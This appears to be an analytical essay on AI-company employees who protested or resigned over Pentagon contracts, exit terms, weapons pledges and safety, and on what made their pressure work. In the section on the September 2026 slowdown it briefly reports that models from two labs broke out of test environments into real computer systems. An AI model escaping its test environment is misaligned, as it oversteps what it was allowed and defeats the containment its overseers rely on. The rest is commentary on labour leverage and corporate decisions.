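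Eight years after that protest, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, the New York Times reported in March 2026. Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, had also just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, which made some officials worry that Google might back out again. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. Employees can apparently make their company a less attractive supplier without resigning, although in this case the Pentagon overcame its doubts within weeks.

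### OpenAI's quick amendment

OpenAI announced new limits on surveillance three days after it signed its own Pentagon deal. Staff had objected to the deal, including research scientist Aidan McLaughlin, who posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". His post drew nearly 500,000 views.

But many people outside the company objected too. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which suggested that customers were switching in protest. Lawyers pointed out gaps in the published terms. Altman told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He seems to have been at least as worried about the company's reputation as about losing researchers.

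OpenAI was also in a good position to ask for changes. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and would probably have found it awkward to lose a second supplier in the same week.

OpenAI's concessions give some idea of whom it was trying to satisfy. It added wording to address purchased data, a gap that outside critics had noticed and that Anthropic had tried to close in its own negotiations. But it does not appear to have arranged the independent legal review that some staff wanted. If OpenAI had mainly feared resignations, it might well have tried to offer the review, since that would have reassured the people most likely to leave. It may also have asked the Pentagon for permission and not gotten it.

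Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, appears to have resigned after the amendment, so her resignation can't have caused it. She was senior, but the Pentagon was buying access to AI models, which OpenAI could provide without her. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any further limits since she left.

### How one person ended a secret

Daniel Kokotajlo could not threaten to resign over OpenAI's exit terms because he had already left. He could only refuse to sign the terms, which required a promise of silence. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Vox's article about the terms, according to AIWI, and dropped its threat to cancel vested equity the next day.

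Publication almost certainly caused the change, since OpenAI had kept such terms for years. It is less clear whether Kokotajlo prompted the article. He had confirmed his refusal on the forum LessWrong six days before publication, and a user there thought his comment might have given the reporter, Kelsey Piper, her first leads. AIWI notes that she has not confirmed this. Sutskever and Jan Leike had also left OpenAI that week, so reporters already had reason to ask former employees about the company.

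One person could achieve so much because OpenAI's arrangement depended on everyone's silence, so anyone who was free to talk could reveal the terms without others joining in. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, a person who acts alone usually changes little unless others follow.

The demand was also easy for OpenAI to meet, because it only had to give up a threat, not a product or a customer. We can learn little from Kokotajlo's success about whether one employee could stop a major contract.

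### The 2018 weapons pledge

Dean, Demis Hassabis and DeepMind signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in 2018, along with thousands of others. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, which the pledge describes as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The pledge does not mention resigning, and no one is assigned to decide whether a signer has broken it.

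Turner nonetheless thought the pledge committed Dean to leave if Google accepted an "all lawful use" contract. Google was trying to build the best AI in the world and supply it to a military that wanted autonomous weapons, and it had given up the right to veto lawful uses. Turner thought anyone who kept improving the model under those conditions was supporting the weapons. He did not accept ignorance as an excuse, because Google had agreed to terms that would keep its staff ignorant. He therefore demanded that signers explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

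Signing the contract arguably broke no promise. Google sells a general-purpose model, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon has used it in an autonomous weapon. The Information reported that the contract says the model is not intended for such weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. This wording may not bind the Pentagon, but it is some evidence of what Google meant to support. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan opposed the deal but said that current models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone.

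Turner's broad reading of "support" would also be hard to apply consistently. Under that reading, an engineer who improves spreadsheet software supports a weapons programme if the Pentagon uses the software to plan it. Most signers probably did not think they were promising to leave any company whose ordinary products might help the military.

An AI model is much closer to a weapon than a spreadsheet is, though, because it could choose the targets. The defence would fail if Google knowingly helped the Pentagon use its model to do that without human control. This could happen under the reported contract, which requires Google to help adjust its filters at the government's request. If engineers removed a filter that blocked autonomous targeting because officers asked them to, Google would clearly be supporting the use of autonomous weapons.

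On the public evidence, signing the deal probably did not break the pledge, but it made a later breach easier to commit and harder to detect. Turner's demand for an explanation is therefore stronger than his demand that signers leave. Dean and Hassabis could say what they would count as support, whether they expect to find out if it happens, and what they would do then. Hassabis's general defense of working with governments doesn't answer these questions.

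Turner also inferred from the weak contract that Dean had never threatened to leave. He may be right, but the contract could have been just as weak if Google's leaders had rejected a private threat. Dean's decision to stay is better evidence, since someone who had made a serious threat would probably have carried it out.

### Coxon and the call for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 without having publicly set a condition for leaving. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

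Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

Four days after his post, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

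Leaders at the AI labs had been moving towards a slowdown for weeks before Coxon resigned, so their support for one is not good evidence that Coxon changed their minds. In late July, 1,224 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

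The executives' accounts fit this history. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". These statements are weak evidence by themselves, since few chief executives would admit that a junior researcher had forced them to act. The July letter and Pachocki's post are much stronger evidence because both were public before Coxon resigned.

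The companies had other reasons to act that week. Over the summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Berkowitz also noted data centres were unpopular, congressional elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected the companies wanted regulation that would favour them or were trying to influence the election.

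Coxon probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay. His post had more than 100 million views within days, and senators responded almost at once. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Dated drafts of the essay would help show how much the resignation mattered. If a nearly finished draft existed on 7 September, Coxon may have changed little except the publication date.

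#### Why this resignation drew so much attention

Researchers who resigned earlier gave almost the same warning as Coxon but reached far fewer people. Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public had become more receptive as opposition to data centres grew. He also describes how repetition can help a claim spread, whether or not it is true. Coxon's larger audience is therefore no evidence that his warning was more accurate than Sharma's.

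Paddo instead credits the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. If Paddo is right, these colleagues contributed as much as Coxon did by leaving. They confirmed what staff at AI companies believe about the danger, which is easier for them to know than whether the danger is real.

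#### What the companies did afterwards

Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but proposed a milder remedy, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The companies had given up even less by endorsing the July letter. The signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Those are larger shares than most protests attract, but the signers were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not their employers to begin one.

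In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later announced a more expensive measure: Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement came nearly twelve weeks after Coxon left, and the public record doesn't show how much he contributed to the decision.

### Robinson and the cancelled launch

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, published his reasons for resigning in the same week of October that the company shelved an Astra model. OpenAI reportedly shelved the model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, which is enough to explain the decision without his resignation. His essay could have made it harder for managers to overrule the tests, but there is no public evidence that they wanted to.

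Robinson's call for AI companies to work more like nuclear plants was too broad to serve as a trigger, because OpenAI could improve its monitoring and say it was responding without changing the culture he criticised. When he left, the company also lost an experienced reader of its safety evidence. Whether he influenced OpenAI more by leaving than he would have by staying depends partly on whether his former colleagues now get more time to plan, which they can see better than outsiders.

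### What the cases suggest

The number of people involved seems to matter most when staff threaten to withhold their work. OpenAI could not have operated after losing 91% of its employees, but Google could easily operate after losing two. Numbers matter much less when someone reveals embarrassing information. Kokotajlo needed no co-signers to do that, and Coxon became influential despite being one researcher among thousands.

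Visibility may help staff even more. In the four disputes where the company changed course, employees and outsiders could see at least part of what people objected to. The exception was Google's 2026 deal, which many Google staff did not know about. Companies can therefore weaken a protest by saying little, even if they punish no one for taking part.

Replaceability is harder to judge, because only the 2023 threat put a company's ability to do its work seriously at risk. Turner believed that Google could not risk losing Dean, but Dean stayed, so this was never tested. At most, the cases suggest that a disputed project will continue if a few people who don't work on it leave.

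Competition can strengthen or weaken a threat to resign, depending on whether companies are competing for staff or for customers. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat believable in 2023. But when a customer can buy similar AI elsewhere, a company may tell its staff that refusing the contract would achieve nothing. The Pentagon's ability to punish a company that refused probably also mattered, though Anthropic refused anyway.

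These are guesses from very few cases. The best comparison is between Google's two Pentagon deals, because the company and the customer were the same. But the number of protesters, the job market, internal communications and the danger of refusing had all changed by the second deal. Any of these changes could explain why Google gave way the first time but not the second, or its leaders may have changed their minds about military work.

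Public cases are also a poor sample of all threats to resign. Suppose AI employees make 100 private threats and 20 succeed, a success rate of 20%. If half of the successes become public but only 5% of the failures do, outsiders will hear about 10 successes and 4 failures, and may think that threats work 71% of the time. But if companies concede quietly and rejected employees resign in public, it could be 5% of the successes and half of the failures that become public. Outsiders would then hear about 1 success and 40 failures, and may think that threats almost never work.

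The most effective threats may go unreported. If executives keep a promise because they expect researchers to leave otherwise, there may be no dispute to report. Failed attempts usually go unreported too, so Turner's account of Google is unusually useful. He recorded what he asked for, whom he asked and when, even though the company signed the deal he was trying to stop.
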